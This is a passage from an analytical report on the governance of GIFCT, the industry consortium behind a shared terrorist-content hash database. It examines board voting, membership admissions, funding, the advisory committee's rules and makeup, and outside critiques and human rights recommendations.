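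Governments also had an interest in what the database contained, because they wanted companies to find and remove more terrorist material, faster, and had much less reason to complain when a company removed too much. The executives who hesitated in 2016 had worried that governments would seek access to the database. By 2020 seven governments were advising the organisation that ran it, although they still could not add hashes themselves. The committee's other members, who had no power to legislate, would have to provide most of the pressure to protect lawful speech.

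## Who controls GIFCT: board seats, admission and money

Five companies sit on GIFCT's Operating Board in 2026. Meta, Microsoft and YouTube have seats because they founded the organisation. Discord and Twitch have at-large seats, which member companies fill by annual election. The chair rotates yearly, but only founders have held it: Meta in 2023, Microsoft in 2024, YouTube in 2025 and Meta again in 2026. The chair of the advisory committee also has a non-voting seat.

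The board makes only the important decisions. It adopts the bylaws and the strategic plan, reviews who sits on the advisory committee, votes on applicants and decides whether members may share hashes from a new attack. Directors do this alongside their jobs at the companies. According to the grant-research site Grantable's summary of GIFCT's tax return for 2024, each director worked one hour a week without pay. The executive director worked full-time for $275,826.

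### How the board opened to other companies

The founders were slow to share their board seats. In 2021 the consultancy BSR (Business for Social Responsibility) recommended expanding the board beyond them, and the advisory committee gave the same advice. GIFCT cites both recommendations as reasons for the governance rules the board adopted in 2024. Under the revised bylaws, the board can have five to seven members, including at least one small platform, according to GIFCT's *Independent Advisory Committee Annual Report 2024 and Forward Plan for 2025* (2025). But the board first shrank to three members because X (formerly Twitter) left, and the first elected companies did not take their seats until 2026.

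The number of elected seats determines whether the founders can still win any vote on which they agree. The table assumes one vote per company and decisions by simple majority.

| Board | Founders | Elected | If the founders vote together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to September 2024 | 4 | 0 | They decide everything |
| September 2024 to the end of 2025 | 3 | 0 | They decide everything |
| 2026 | 3 | 2 | They win 3 to 2 |
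| With a third elected seat | 3 | 3 | They can block a proposal but need one more vote to pass one |
| At the maximum of seven | 3 | 4 | The elected companies can outvote them |

At its member meeting in November 2026, GIFCT described an additional at-large seat as a priority for the year. Companies standing for election presented their plans at the meeting, and GIFCT said it would announce the results after voting ended. If a third elected company joins the board and all three founders stay, the founders will lose their majority for the first time.

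They would still have a good deal of influence over who joins them. GIFCT's *Membership* page lists Meta, Facebook and Instagram as separate members, and does the same for Microsoft, LinkedIn and GitHub. If each member has its own vote, Meta and Microsoft get several votes each in the at-large elections on top of their own seats. The first two winners, Twitch and Discord, are also not small platforms in the ordinary sense, though the bylaws may define the term differently. Amazon owns Twitch, and Discord has well over 100 million users.

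The other members can hold elected companies accountable by replacing them after a year, but they have no such power over the founders. On its *Governance* page, GIFCT mentions no term or election for the founders' seats, though it doesn't call them permanent.

### How a company joins

A company that wants to join must meet six criteria, which GIFCT publishes in its annual reports. It needs:

- public rules that explicitly prohibit terrorist or violent extremist activity
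- a way to receive, review and act on reports of illegal or prohibited activity, and to handle users' appeals
- a desire to explore new technical solutions
- regular public transparency reports containing data
- a public commitment to respect human rights, in line with the UN's principles for business
- support for civil society groups that challenge terrorism and violent extremism

An outsider could quickly check some of these criteria, such as whether a company has published a transparency report. Others, such as the desire to explore new solutions, are matters of opinion. None of them concerns a company's owners, home country or competitors.

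Few small companies meet all six criteria at the start, so GIFCT arranges free help. Until 2024 Tech Against Terrorism provided most of it, and BSR advised on human rights. GIFCT's *Annual and Transparency Report 2023* (2024) counts 17 companies in this process in 2023, ten of which had started earlier. Four of the 17 published their first transparency report, and seven made a public commitment on human rights. Five companies became members that year. The criteria therefore do some good before companies are admitted, which is a fair argument against relaxing them to add members.

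GIFCT redesigned the process in the third quarter of 2024, and since 2025 its own staff have run it as the Membership Advisory Program. This ended Tech Against Terrorism's role as trainer. GIFCT's grants to organisations fell from about $1 million in 2023 to $489,000 in 2024. Of the 2024 total, $214,000 went to the Online Harms Foundation, the charity behind Tech Against Terrorism, and the rest went to King's College London, which houses GIFCT's research network.

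The advisory committee had asked for the change. Its chair wrote in the 2023 report that GIFCT should take charge of bringing in members and checking their compliance, and the committee later said this would make it clearer how GIFCT evaluates applicants. That may well be right, but under the old arrangement an outside trainer that had worked with an applicant for months could form its own view of whether the applicant met the criteria, which would have made a refusal by the board harder to justify. GIFCT's staff, by contrast, answer to the same board that votes on the application. This advantage was limited, though, because Tech Against Terrorism took GIFCT's money and was never fully independent of it.

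### TikTok, Yubo and Pornhub's parent

The best-known dispute over admission concerns TikTok, which applied but did not get in. Paresh Dave reported in WIRED in September 2024 that the board had considered the application in March 2023 and that two of the four directors had abstained.

Whether two abstentions can block an application depends on the voting rule. Suppose four directors are present, and two vote yes while two abstain. If only the votes cast count, the application passes by two to nil. If it needs a majority of the directors present, it fails because it is one vote short of the three required. Many American nonprofit boards use the second rule, under which an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Abstaining is also more comfortable for a director, who can keep a competitor out without voting against it.

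TikTok competes with YouTube, Facebook and Instagram for viewers and advertisers, so their owners had a commercial reason to keep it out. But in the same month TikTok's chief executive faced a hostile hearing in Congress about the company's Chinese parent, ByteDance. An American company might reasonably have hesitated to vouch for TikTok that spring, even if it had nothing to gain from excluding it.

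TikTok's later admission doesn't settle the matter. It was one of seven platforms that joined in 2025, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). By then Congress had passed a law banning TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance sold it, so the political risk had grown, and TikTok was still a competitor. But GIFCT itself had changed, with new bylaws, a new admission process and one fewer director. Perhaps the abstaining directors had only wanted more time. Even so, TikTok and the existing members could not share hashes with each other through GIFCT for about two years.

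The board admitted other companies in 2023, including Yubo, a French social app popular with teenagers, which had access to the database by the end of the year. Yubo is much smaller than TikTok and had none of its political troubles, so its admission fits both explanations. But the board also admitted BitChute that year, a British video site notorious for hosting far-right material, so it can't have been rejecting every company that might embarrass it. BitChute was no longer among the members listed on GIFCT's website in September 2026.

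Pornhub's parent company, Aylo, whose bid WIRED also investigated, does not appear there either, nor does Pornhub. Nothing in the six criteria excludes a pornography company. Pornhub hosts users' videos, so it could receive footage of an attack and would then have a use for the database. However, people who appeared in videos on Aylo's sites without their consent have sued the company, and a director could honestly have doubted its commitment to human rights. The criteria are loose enough that outsiders could not tell a refusal on those grounds from one meant to avoid bad publicity.

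### Do rivals control access to a safety tool?

The charge is correct if taken literally. Only members can use the hash database, and the board decides who becomes a member. The companies on the board, which held every vote in March 2023, compete with some of the applicants.

It is less clear that the founders gain much from keeping a competitor out. Meta and YouTube lose nothing when another service checks its uploads against the database, and they benefit if it also adds hashes, because the same videos turn up on all of them. Excluding a large competitor therefore makes a founder's own moderation harder. Any gain would be in reputation, since a company outside GIFCT can look careless about terrorism, and GIFCT tells prospective members that joining enhances a company's credibility with policymakers.

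An excluded company can still compute hashes of whatever it finds and run Hasher-Matcher-Actioner, the matching software that Meta has released to the public. But the software is of limited use without other companies' hashes, and only GIFCT can provide those hashes and the messages that members exchange during an attack.

GIFCT's defenders reply that members take on legal and human rights risks with every company they admit. Screening applicants makes the database safer, because a member can add hashes that other companies will act on. A government that controlled or could pressure a member might try to add hashes of videos showing protests or its own abuses, and might use matches to find the people who posted them. GIFCT makes companies sign an information-sharing agreement and follow a code of conduct before they can use the database, and BSR carried out quick human rights assessments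 of several applicants in 2023.

However, the need for a strict test doesn't mean that the applicant's competitors should apply it. A small panel with no commercial stake could apply the same six criteria, and the board could keep a right to object in writing. The founders would be as well protected against a dangerous member as they are now, and a rejected applicant would learn why it had failed.

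Their other reply is that GIFCT has clearly been open to new members. It had 27 members at the end of 2023 (WIRED's count in 2024 was 25), 33 a year later and 44 in November 2026. The companies that joined in 2025 and 2026 include TikTok, Snap and Bluesky, which all compete with Meta. If the founders had a policy of shutting out competitors, they have abandoned it.

The totals slightly overstate GIFCT's growth. One of the five new members in 2023 was Meta, although Facebook and Instagram already belonged. The advisory committee complained in its report on 2024 that many members were subsidiaries, so growth had done little to diversify the membership by region, language or size. It also wrote that the new members were not platforms with "high evidence" of terrorist and violent extremist content, but it did not blame the board, since many of the riskier platforms may have no interest in joining.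 The charge that GIFCT excludes companies is therefore much more accurate for 2023 than for 2026. Companies that never apply now probably leave a larger gap in the membership than those GIFCT rejects.

### X on the board

The board treated a founding member whose standards were falling very differently from an applicant. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, dismissed much of its staff, including many who worked on moderation, and later renamed it X. The company kept its seat on GIFCT's board for almost two more years. WIRED reported that the other directors could have removed it but did not.

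X might have had trouble getting in as a new applicant. The six membership criteria include regular transparency reporting, and X published no full global transparency report between Musk's takeover and September 2024, although it published the reports that EU law required. TikTok needed directors to vote for it, and two abstentions were enough to keep it out, whereas X was already a member and could stay unless the others acted to remove it.

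The other three had some decent reasons for doing nothing. X was still one of the main places where footage of an attack would appear, and if expelled, it might have stopped sharing hashes and answering messages in an emergency. Removing X would also have meant ruling that its moderation was no longer good enough, and Meta, Microsoft and YouTube may not have wanted a rule that the board could later apply to them. The second reason is less creditable, and it would apply in any consortium whose members have to judge one another.

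X gave up its board seat in September 2024, but at the end of that year GIFCT still listed it among the members using the database or connecting to it. A company can evidently leave the board and keep cooperating, so the fear of losing X altogether may have been exaggerated. X left by choice, though, and might have reacted differently to being expelled.

For more than a year after its departure, three companies made all the decisions. Any attempt to remove one would have depended on the other two, so the board was no better able to discipline a founder than before.

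### Who pays

GIFCT spent about $4 million a year in 2022 and 2023, but much less in 2024. These figures come from its tax returns:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.77 million | $3.27 million | $3.21 million |
| Spending | $4.10 million | $4.20 million | $3.31 million |
| Assets at the end of the year | $6.08 million | $5.12 million | $4.88 million |

The cut in grants accounted for more than half of the fall in spending in 2024. Nearly all of GIFCT's revenue comes from members. GIFCT reported contributions of $3,207,500 for 2024, almost exactly the revenue on its tax return. For 2023, it reported contributions of $3,725,000, about $450,000 more than the revenue on that year's return. A payment promised in one year and recorded in another could explain the difference.

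GIFCT spent more than it received in all three years. It said in its 2023 report that the founders' initial investments kept it out of deficit that year. Its assets at the end of 2024 would have covered nearly 18 months of spending at that year's rate, if it could have used all of them. This gives GIFCT limited financial independence, because a founder could not close it within weeks by leaving. But the reserve is shrinking, and it earned only $290 in investment income in 2024.

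At the end of 2021 GIFCT began suggesting contributions to all members, scaled to their revenue. For 2023 it sorted contributors into four bands, the highest starting at $1 million. For 2024 it used only two bands, above and below $750,000. Contributions came to $3.2 million, so at most four companies can have been in the upper band. If Meta, Microsoft and YouTube were all in it, they provided at least 70% of the money. On that assumption the three could outvote the rest of the board in 2026, and GIFCT would have struggled to replace any one of them as a donor.

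Very little of this money goes to the database. GIFCT attributed $183,753 of its 2024 spending to the database and incident response combined, compared with $1.1 million to supporting its members. Extra members therefore probably add little to computing costs, but they take up staff time. Until 2024, a company could belong to GIFCT without paying.

According to WIRED, GIFCT planned to require minimum contributions from 2025 and to make eligibility for the board depend on payment. There is a good case for requiring contributions, because companies that benefit from the database should help to pay for it and GIFCT would depend less on its founders. Making board eligibility depend on payment is harder to defend, because it ties votes to money in an organisation that wants at least one small platform on its board. A fee scaled to revenue would not necessarily exclude small companies, but a high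 flat fee would reserve the elected seats for large ones. Small sites with a serious terrorism problem and few staff would find it hardest to pay. The advisory committee planned to spend part of 2025 advising GIFCT on how to admit more companies with limited capacity.

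## The advisory committee of governments and civil society

Governments and civil society take part in GIFCT's governance through its Independent Advisory Committee, which has no vote on the Operating Board. The committee meets at least four times a year, before the board's meetings, and writes an annual report with recommendations.

GIFCT and the committee have described the committee's job differently. In its first formal annual report (GIFCT, 2024), the committee wrote that its mission included holding the board and GIFCT "to account on delivery and outputs", and it reported difficulties in its relationship with both. In a June 2025 letter thanking the departing chair, Ghayda Hassan, GIFCT (2025) described the committee's purpose as "strategic, substantive advice in support of our mission". Advisers can give good advice without asking difficult questions, but a committee that holds GIFCT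 to account also needs information, some independence from the companies and a way to get its judgements acted on.

### The groups that stayed out

In February 2020, before the committee existed, a coalition of human rights groups wrote to the four founding companies, which were inviting people to apply for seats. The signatories raised concerns about the committee and about GIFCT's growing role in regulating online content, according to the copy of the letter on the website of APC, an international internet rights network. GIFCT's interim director replied privately in April, but this did not satisfy them, and on 28 July they wrote to Nicholas Rasmussen, the new executive director. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, organised this second letter, according to Rights and Security International's *RSI Joins Human Rights NGOs in Coalition Letter to Global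 Internet* (2020).

In the version that Human Rights Watch (2020) posted, the signatories complained that the database was growing in use and scope while GIFCT remained opaque. They thought that the committee's mandate included too little on human rights, that its structure put civil society at a disadvantage, and that NGOs on it would not be independent. They also feared that governments on the committee would encourage censorship outside the law.

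An official who wants a post removed usually needs a legal basis, and the author can challenge the order in court. If the official instead persuades a company that the post breaks the company's own rules, the author has no order to challenge. Governments on the committee can't add hashes to the database, so they can't censor anything directly. But a seat gives them regular access to companies they can also regulate, and those companies may take a suggestion from a government more seriously than one from a university.

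The signatories said they had chosen not to apply for seats because GIFCT had not addressed their concerns. Staying out meant GIFCT could not use their names to lend credibility to a body they considered badly designed. It also left the seats to people more willing to sit beside governments, which probably made the committee less likely to press the signatories' case.

### How the rules changed

GIFCT had interim terms of reference for the committee on its website in 2021. It probably wrote them before June 2020, because they list Kenya among the initial members, still to be confirmed, but the members it announced that month included Ghana and not Kenya. In January 2026 GIFCT posted a much longer version, which is still labelled a draft.

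| | Interim terms, 2021 | Terms posted in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government seats | Never a majority | Never a majority; six to eight seats |
| Non-governmental seats | At least 12 at the start | Always 60% of the committee; 12 to 15 seats |
| Choice of chair | No procedure | Election by the members, with the board's endorsement |
| Chair's pay | No provision | GIFCT pays the chair as a contractor |
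| Chair's seat on the board | Non-voting | Non-voting |
| Committee decisions | Consensus, with a vote in exceptional cases | Majority vote, with dissenting views attached |
| Board's answer to advice | No duty to answer | Formal response and structured feedback |
| Board minutes | No duty to share | Summaries go to the committee |

Both versions admit only governments that belong to the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of states that have pledged to protect human rights on the internet. This excludes Russia and China, for example, and a government that leaves the coalition loses its eligibility. The requirement is a sensible minimum, but it does not address the concern in the 2020 letter. The signatories were worried about the governments already on the committee, and a state can belong to the coalition and still pressure a company to remove lawful speech.

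The most useful addition is the requirement that the board reply to the annual report and to recommendations the committee makes during the year. Under the interim terms, the board did not have to reply to the committee's advice, so in Bovens's terms the arrangement was only consultation. However, the new terms set no deadline, and the board has to reply only to the committee, not to the public.

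Other parts of the committee's mandate became weaker. The interim terms required it to "evaluate" the role and impact of GIFCT's membership criteria, but the later terms require it to "advise on" them. The committee was originally responsible for ensuring that GIFCT's work complied with human rights law. It must now do so in coordination with GIFCT and legal advisers, so it shares the task with the organisation whose work it is examining.

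GIFCT's 2025 call for new members, *Membership, Independent Advisory Committee*, included a more demanding duty, to evaluate whether member companies keep their commitments. This would have been a real check on the companies, but it appears in neither version of the terms. The committee would also have struggled to carry it out, because GIFCT's staff must answer its requests for information only "to the extent it is possible", and the terms give the committee no right to obtain anything from the companies themselves.

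The 2026 terms also restrict how advisers may speak. The committee delivers its formal advice with "a single voice", through the chair or the secretariat. A member who writes separately to the executive director or the board's chair about the committee's work should copy in the committee's chair and secretariat. Members may use what they hear in meetings but may not reveal who said it. If two-thirds of the committee agree, it can expel a member whose conduct, which includes damaging GIFCT's reputation, has made their position untenable. Only fellow advisers can vote for expulsion, so the companies can't silence a critic this way by themselves. But an adviser who wants to tell a newspaper that GIFCT has done something badly wrong would have to consider the risk of expulsion.

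The later terms contain stricter rules on conflicts of interest, with one large gap. The interim terms only required committee members to declare an interest and stay out of the discussion. Now they should not normally seek money from GIFCT or join its working groups, and they must sign a policy that bars them and their employers from profiting from GIFCT or its member companies. The policy does not apply when a member company starts a specialised project and needs to contract an adviser for their expertise. Meta could therefore hire a committee member as a consultant while the committee was advising a board on which Meta sits. Many experts on online extremism do work for platforms, so a total ban might leave few candidates. A requirement to publish such contracts would have dealt with much of the problem.

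### The chair

The chair matters more than any other member because only the chair attends board meetings. The chair also sets the committee's agenda, leads the writing of the annual report and manages the replacement of members. Under the 2026 terms, the chair may not represent a government or a GIFCT member company. The members elect the chair, but the board endorses the winner and writes the job description, which the committee must approve.

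GIFCT pays the chair, while the other members are volunteers. Paying the chair is reasonable because the job takes a lot of time and, without pay, would tend to go to people whose employers could spare them. But the chair then depends for this income on the organisation that the committee is supposed to judge. A fee fixed in advance for the chair's whole term would reduce the risk, but the terms don't specify the amount or who sets it.

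If the chair breaks the terms or the code of conduct, or if most of the committee complains, the board will ask the vice-chair to take over until a successor is in place. The terms do not specify who decides whether the chair has broken a rule, so the board could apparently decide this itself.

Hassan was a founding member in 2020 and chaired the committee for three years, until June 2025. Both versions of the terms limit membership to three years, with a little leeway to stagger departures, and the later version limits a chair to two years in that role. Hassan served for roughly five years, well beyond that leeway. This may have helped the committee, since a chair who remembers old promises is harder to put off, but it suggests that GIFCT treated the limits loosely.

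In October 2025 GIFCT (2025) introduced Jonathan Russell as the committee's new chair. Russell had been vice-chair and was international director of Violence Prevention Network, an organisation that works against extremism. He had previously worked on terrorism prevention in Meta's safety policy team. The terms don't exclude former employees of member companies, and someone who has worked inside a platform knows what to ask for. But Meta took the chair of GIFCT's board a few months later, and a critic of GIFCT could object to a former Meta employee chairing the committee while Meta chaired the board. A waiting period for former employees would be easy to add.

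### Who sits on the committee

Since 2020 the committee's composition has moved further from what its rules require. The table gives the non-governmental share in two ways because the terms are unclear about how to count the European Union and the UN counter-terrorism directorate.

| | Civil society | Governments | Intergovernmental | Civil society share | Share if intergovernmental bodies count as non-governmental |
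|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 12 | 7 | 2 | 57% | 67% |
| Report on 2024 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 50% | 60% |
| Web page stored in August 2026 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 56% | 67% |
| Web page stored in November 2026 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 27% | 45% |

The seat ranges suggest that intergovernmental bodies count towards the 60%, since every permitted combination then meets the rule. Without them, a committee with eight governments and three intergovernmental bodies would need 17 non-governmental members to reach 60%, and the terms allow at most 15. However, the terms list intergovernmental bodies separately from non-governmental members, which suggests that they do not count, and it is odd to call an official of the European Commission non-governmental.

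Civil society held 10 of the committee's 20 seats, according to the committee's report on 2024, which GIFCT published. That satisfied the rule against a government majority. It would fail the 60% rule on the strict reading and meet it exactly on the loose one, but GIFCT posted that rule only in January 2026, so it may not have applied at the time. The committee more clearly fell short of GIFCT's description in its 2025 call for members, where GIFCT said that most of the committee came from civil society, although the latest count was exactly half.

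The lists from 2026 are harder to interpret. A copy of GIFCT's governance page stored on 26 August names ten civil society members, while a copy from 13 November names only three of them. If the shorter list is complete, governments hold six of the 11 seats. That would break the 60% rule on either reading, as well as the rule against a government majority, which has been in the terms from the start.

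The shorter list was already in circulation in June, so the two copies do not establish that seven advisers left in the autumn. The August copy may be an older version of the page, or GIFCT may have changed the list more than once. In both copies the headings for the chair, vice-chair and secretariat have no names under them, and Russell appears on neither list. The posts may have been vacant, or GIFCT may have let the page fall out of date while it prepared to replace the committee. Russell had spoken of 20 "experts, organizations, and governments" when he took over, so if the list of 11 was accurate, the committee had lost nearly half its members within about a year. Either way, an outsider could not tell from GIFCT's website who was advising it.

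Both lists include the same six governments: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. Ghana, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had seats in 2020 but are on neither list. The terms require the membership to reflect global diversity, but it includes no government from Africa, Asia or Latin America. On the longer list, nine of the ten civil society members sit as individuals, and the tenth represents RSIS, a graduate school in Singapore. Individuals may speak more freely than delegates, but no organisation or affected community can recall them, and they carry less weight alongside six governments.

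The balance of seats also matters less than it seems, because the 60% rule does not cover attendance. The quorum is 60% of all members, whoever they represent, which means 12 in a committee of 20. If all eight government members and only four others attended, the governments could carry any vote alone. This is plausible because officials attend as part of their jobs, while the others give up their own time. GIFCT covers the costs of non-governmental members who ask, which helps with travel, but it doesn't pay them for the hours they put in.

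### What happened to 31 recommendations

In its report on 2023, the committee made 31 recommendations under three goals: more transparency between GIFCT, the board and the committee, a larger and more diverse membership, and a stronger board. Some were quite modest, such as a request, in the extracts GIFCT published, for early consultation on the date, place and agenda of GIFCT's annual summit. After three years, the committee was still working out with the board what each of the three bodies was responsible for.

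The committee noted in the same report that GIFCT had formally responded to its earlier advice and carried out several of the recommendations. GIFCT's governance page lists a response from the Operating Board directly after the 2023 report, but no separate response to the report on 2024.

The committee delivered that next report on 11 March 2025 and commended GIFCT for progress on "many" of the 31. GIFCT had streamlined its working groups, drawn more companies into them and focused them on practical tools. It had reviewed its funding model and activated its emergency procedures for attacks outside the United States. It had held events for members and others in Singapore, online and during the UN General Assembly. The board had also adopted its new bylaws.

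The committee did not go through the recommendations one by one, so its report does not show how many GIFCT adopted, rejected or forgot. The report also gives no example of progress on transparency, although that was one of the three goals. Most of the advice GIFCT followed concerned growth and efficiency, which the companies had reasons to want anyway. The bylaws are a better sign of influence, because they could eventually end the founders' majority.

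In the foreword to the report, the committee's chair wrote that the board and GIFCT "have the prerogative to ignore advice the IAC gives", provided that they tell the committee why. An advisory body cannot expect much more. If the board had to accept every recommendation, the advisers would be making its decisions, and having to give reasons makes it more awkward to reject good advice. But a board is under little pressure when only the committee sees its reasons. Publishing the 31 recommendations in a table, with the board's answer beside each, would have taken almost no effort.

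For 2025 the committee replaced its list of 31 requests with three priorities and eight performance indicators. It had a fair argument for this, since a small staff can't act on so many requests at once, and a long list lets the board pick the easy ones. The priorities are more worrying. The committee planned to give quarterly briefings on new threats, answer member companies' questions and recommend particular companies for GIFCT to recruit. It wanted to work more closely with the board to ensure "the best value for GIFCT member companies". None of the eight indicators concerns lawful posts that companies remove by mistake, and transparency is no longer a goal. The committee said it would keep its independence, but volunteers who spend their time serving the companies have less time to scrutinize them.

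The committee also suggested that GIFCT consult governments, companies and human rights groups to reconsider how far the database should extend beyond UN terrorist listings. The database already went beyond those listings, so the committee probably wanted it to go further. The 2020 letter had complained, among other things, about the database's widening scope, but the groups that made that complaint were not on the committee to argue against expansion.

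Timing also weakened the committee's advice. Under the 2026 terms, the annual report is due by the end of September so it can shape the following year's priorities. The report on 2024 arrived in March 2025, and the committee fitted its priorities to a strategic plan that GIFCT had drawn up for 2025 to 2027. In the stored copy of the governance page from November 2026, the latest annual report is still the one on 2024.

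### Can the committee hold GIFCT to account?

The committee does best on the first part of Bovens's test, whether GIFCT must explain itself. The 2026 terms require the board to answer the committee's recommendations, share summaries of board minutes and send its chair or a substitute to the committee's quarterly meetings, which is more than most outsiders get from an industry body.

The advisory committee can question and judge GIFCT, but only on what GIFCT chooses to show it. The terms give advisers no right to inspect entries in the database or to see how a company handled a match. It is far easier for them to judge whether GIFCT held enough events or admitted enough companies than whether it caused the removal of a news report. Their reports tend to cover the subjects that are easier to judge.

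The committee largely fails the part of Bovens's test that concerns consequences. Courtney Radsch, a press-freedom advocate, has said that GIFCT's advisers had no real power, and formally this is correct. They cannot block a budget, reject an applicant, remove a director or suspend a company. They can criticise GIFCT in a report, and bad publicity can count as a consequence under the test. A harsh report backed by six or eight governments would embarrass the founders. But the terms do not oblige GIFCT to publish the committee's reports, and the one on 2024 was polite even where it recorded failures. Individual governments could punish the companies through legislation, but they could do that without a committee.

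The advisory committee has no power over the founders, but its advice in 2021 may have helped to open the board to elected companies. The founders took five years to do so and could have refused at any point without penalty.

The board has more power over the committee than the reverse. GIFCT pays the chair and employs the secretariat, and the board endorses new members and can start the process of replacing a chair. Neither version of the terms gives the committee a say in whether it continues to exist.

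### The new advisory council

GIFCT announced a new Independent Advisory Council on 18 November 2026, ten months after it posted the committee's detailed terms. The next day, in an account of its annual member meeting, it described the change as a move towards "a more flexible, integrated, and expertise-driven model". It presented both the change and the extra elected seat on the board as ways of strengthening its governance.

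Each of those adjectives could describe a better body or a weaker one. A flexible council could bring in the right people for each problem without having to keep 20 or more seats filled, which the committee evidently found hard. But if GIFCT picks the advisers for each question, it can also avoid those who gave unwelcome answers before. An integrated council might see more of GIFCT's work, including the working groups that committee members could not normally join, but it might also lose some of its distance from the staff. Choosing members for their expertise could reduce the number of governments, as the groups behind the 2020 letter would presumably like. It could also favour specialists in terrorism over people who know what it is like to have a lawful post removed.

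Whether the council has more power than the committee depends on which of the committee's rights it keeps. The non-voting seat let the committee speak at the meetings where the companies make decisions, and because the committee elected its own chair, the companies did not choose who filled that seat. The limit on governments stopped them from outvoting the other members, at least on paper. The right to a reply from the board is probably the most important, because without it GIFCT could ignore advice and give no reasons, as it could under the interim terms.

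## What outsiders can check at GIFCT: disclosure, audit and appeal

GIFCT's advisers could not inspect the hash database, and GIFCT gives governments no access to it. Journalists, researchers and people whose posts match an entry cannot inspect it either, so they depend on what GIFCT and its members choose to publish.

### The content cartel argument

In early 2020 Douek gave the best-known criticism of this arrangement its name. A "content cartel" is an arrangement in which platforms work together to remove material or people from their services without adequate oversight. Ordinary cartels hide, whereas companies advertise these ones and governments often ask for them. Douek's case against them runs roughly as follows:

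1. When a company wrongly treats a post as terrorist material, the damage normally stops at its own service. If it shares that judgement, other services are much more likely to remove the post too.
2. Sharing hides who is responsible. The user deals with the service that removed the post and cannot tell which company made the original judgement.
3. Large companies end up setting standards for small ones. Platforms no longer test each other's policies by drawing the line in different places, and their agreement can look like an independent consensus when it comes from a single decision.
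4. Cooperation looks responsible, so companies get credit for it even when nobody outside can check the results.

How far an error spreads depends on what companies do with a match. Douek acknowledges that GIFCT does not require them to remove anything, but doubts that most small companies have time to look at each matching post. *Human Rights Assessment*, a study of GIFCT by Allison-Hope, Andersen and Morgan (2021) for the consultancy BSR, instead cites people familiar with small companies who said these firms often review posts by hand because they lack the technology to do it automatically. Yet small companies also said the database had greatly increased the amount they removed, which gives the same few reviewers more decisions to make. Large companies treated the database mainly as a source of tips.

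One bad entry in an older database had wide effects. In 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British body that lists child abuse images for internet providers to block, added the cover of an album by the rock band Scorpions. Providers blocked the band's Wikipedia entry, and most people in Britain could not edit Wikipedia at all. People soon notice an error that affects Wikipedia, but they might miss one that affects a little-known song or a local news clip.

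The point about responsibility is harder to answer. In WIRED in 2019, Emma Llansó of the Center for Democracy and Technology objected that nobody outside the companies knew what the database contained, that no independent body could audit it or hear an appeal, and that services did not tell users when the database had played a part in a removal. GIFCT has since published its rules for what may enter the database, but users can't tell from them which company applied the rules to a particular video.

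Douek singled out the "glorification" of terrorism as a vague category that each company should decide on openly and by itself. It is now the largest category in the database. Allison-Hope and colleagues noted that members can limit the database's effect on their policies by using only some categories of hashes. A company that ignored the glorification label would keep its own policy, but outsiders don't know which companies, if any, do so.

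Douek wanted companies to keep cooperating, because material that one platform bans tends to move to another and small firms cannot build detection tools as good as those of large ones. JustPaste.it, a text-sharing site run by one man in Poland, became popular with Islamic State's supporters, and its owner struggled to moderate posts in Arabic. Joining GIFCT gave him an alternative to removing everything in Arabic. Douek also thought that a small company might find it easier to refuse an official's request if it could point to an established common process.

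The proposed remedy was to limit cooperation and supervise it. Companies could share decisions about material that is illegal and fairly easy to define, such as child abuse images, and perhaps about footage of extreme violence. Independent experts would need the power to demand information. Published statistics should reward accuracy, since a company that reports only the number of hashes it adds has a reason to add more. A successful appeal at one service should also correct the shared entry, so that the user does not have to appeal again at every other service.

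The premise that errors spread is the least certain part of the argument, because it depends on how often companies remove matching posts without reviewing them. Only the companies have those figures, so they cannot fairly fault critics for not producing them.

### What BSR recommended

GIFCT commissioned BSR's assessment in its first year as a separate organisation. Between December 2020 and May 2021, Allison-Hope and colleagues compared GIFCT's strategy, governance and activities with international human rights law and the UN's principles on business and human rights. They consulted the member companies and about 40 other people and organisations, including victims of terrorism and people affected by the removal of lawful posts. GIFCT paid for the work, and BSR kept editorial control.

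The assessors looked mainly at what GIFCT should do in future and did not carry out an audit. They left the conduct of individual companies out of scope and did not have time to review the two emergency activations up to that point. They could not say how many hashes were wrong. Nearly everyone they consulted agreed that someone outside the companies should check, and disagreed mostly about how.

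Their 47 recommendations included several that would have changed who could see and decide things:

- A person at the contributing company should approve every hash before it enters the database, ideally after two colleagues have reviewed it.
- Outsiders should review the database every year, with the ability to challenge and remove entries, and publish the results.
- GIFCT should publish the minutes of its board and advisory committee, with redactions where necessary.
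- After two years, GIFCT should consider a board on which companies hold half the votes and civil society and academics hold the other half. Governments should have no seats.

The people BSR consulted disagreed about the last proposal, and the split was not simply between companies and their critics. Supporters thought votes would make outsiders more committed and GIFCT more accountable. Opponents feared that the companies would capture any civil society directors, and preferred a stronger advisory committee. The committee later had little access to information and no power over the board, which weakens the case for that alternative. But the companies could still capture civil society directors, since those from small charities would depend on them for information.

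### What GIFCT adopted

GIFCT published the assessment and its response on 20 July 2021. In *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Preventing Terrorist and Violent Extremist Exploitation* (2021), GIFCT promised to be open about its progress and to meet its stakeholders again in six months. The executive director's letter, *HRIA Response Letter by Nick Rasmussen* (2021), listed 24 recommendations for the next six to 12 months and ten for the longer term, which leaves 13 on which work had begun.

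Eight of the ten postponed recommendations concerned human approval of hashes, access for outsiders, control of the database or the board, or figures on how companies used the database. The other two were to pay stipends to outside participants and to hire a human rights director. Rasmussen accepted BSR's recommendation to publish minutes but changed it to "summaries of minutes".

| BSR's recommendation | GIFCT's answer in 2021 | Position since then |
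|---|---|---|
| Define terrorist material by behaviour more than by group | Under way | Adopted in the database's rules and labels |
| Annual statement by the advisory committee | Within 6 to 12 months | Adopted, with a first formal report on 2023 |
| Published recommendations and replies between committee and board | Exchange within 6 to 12 months | The 2026 terms require a reply but not its publication |
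| Published minutes | Summaries within 6 to 12 months | The 2026 terms send summaries of board minutes to the committee |
| Human approval of every hash | Longer term | Entries must fit the rules; the 2024 report mentions no duty of human approval |
| Yearly outside review of hashes | Longer term | A working group studied the database in 2024 |
| Access for researchers | Longer term | Only member companies have access |
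| Company figures on use of the database | Longer term | Not among the six membership criteria |
| Half the board's votes for outsiders | Review after two years | New seats have gone to companies |

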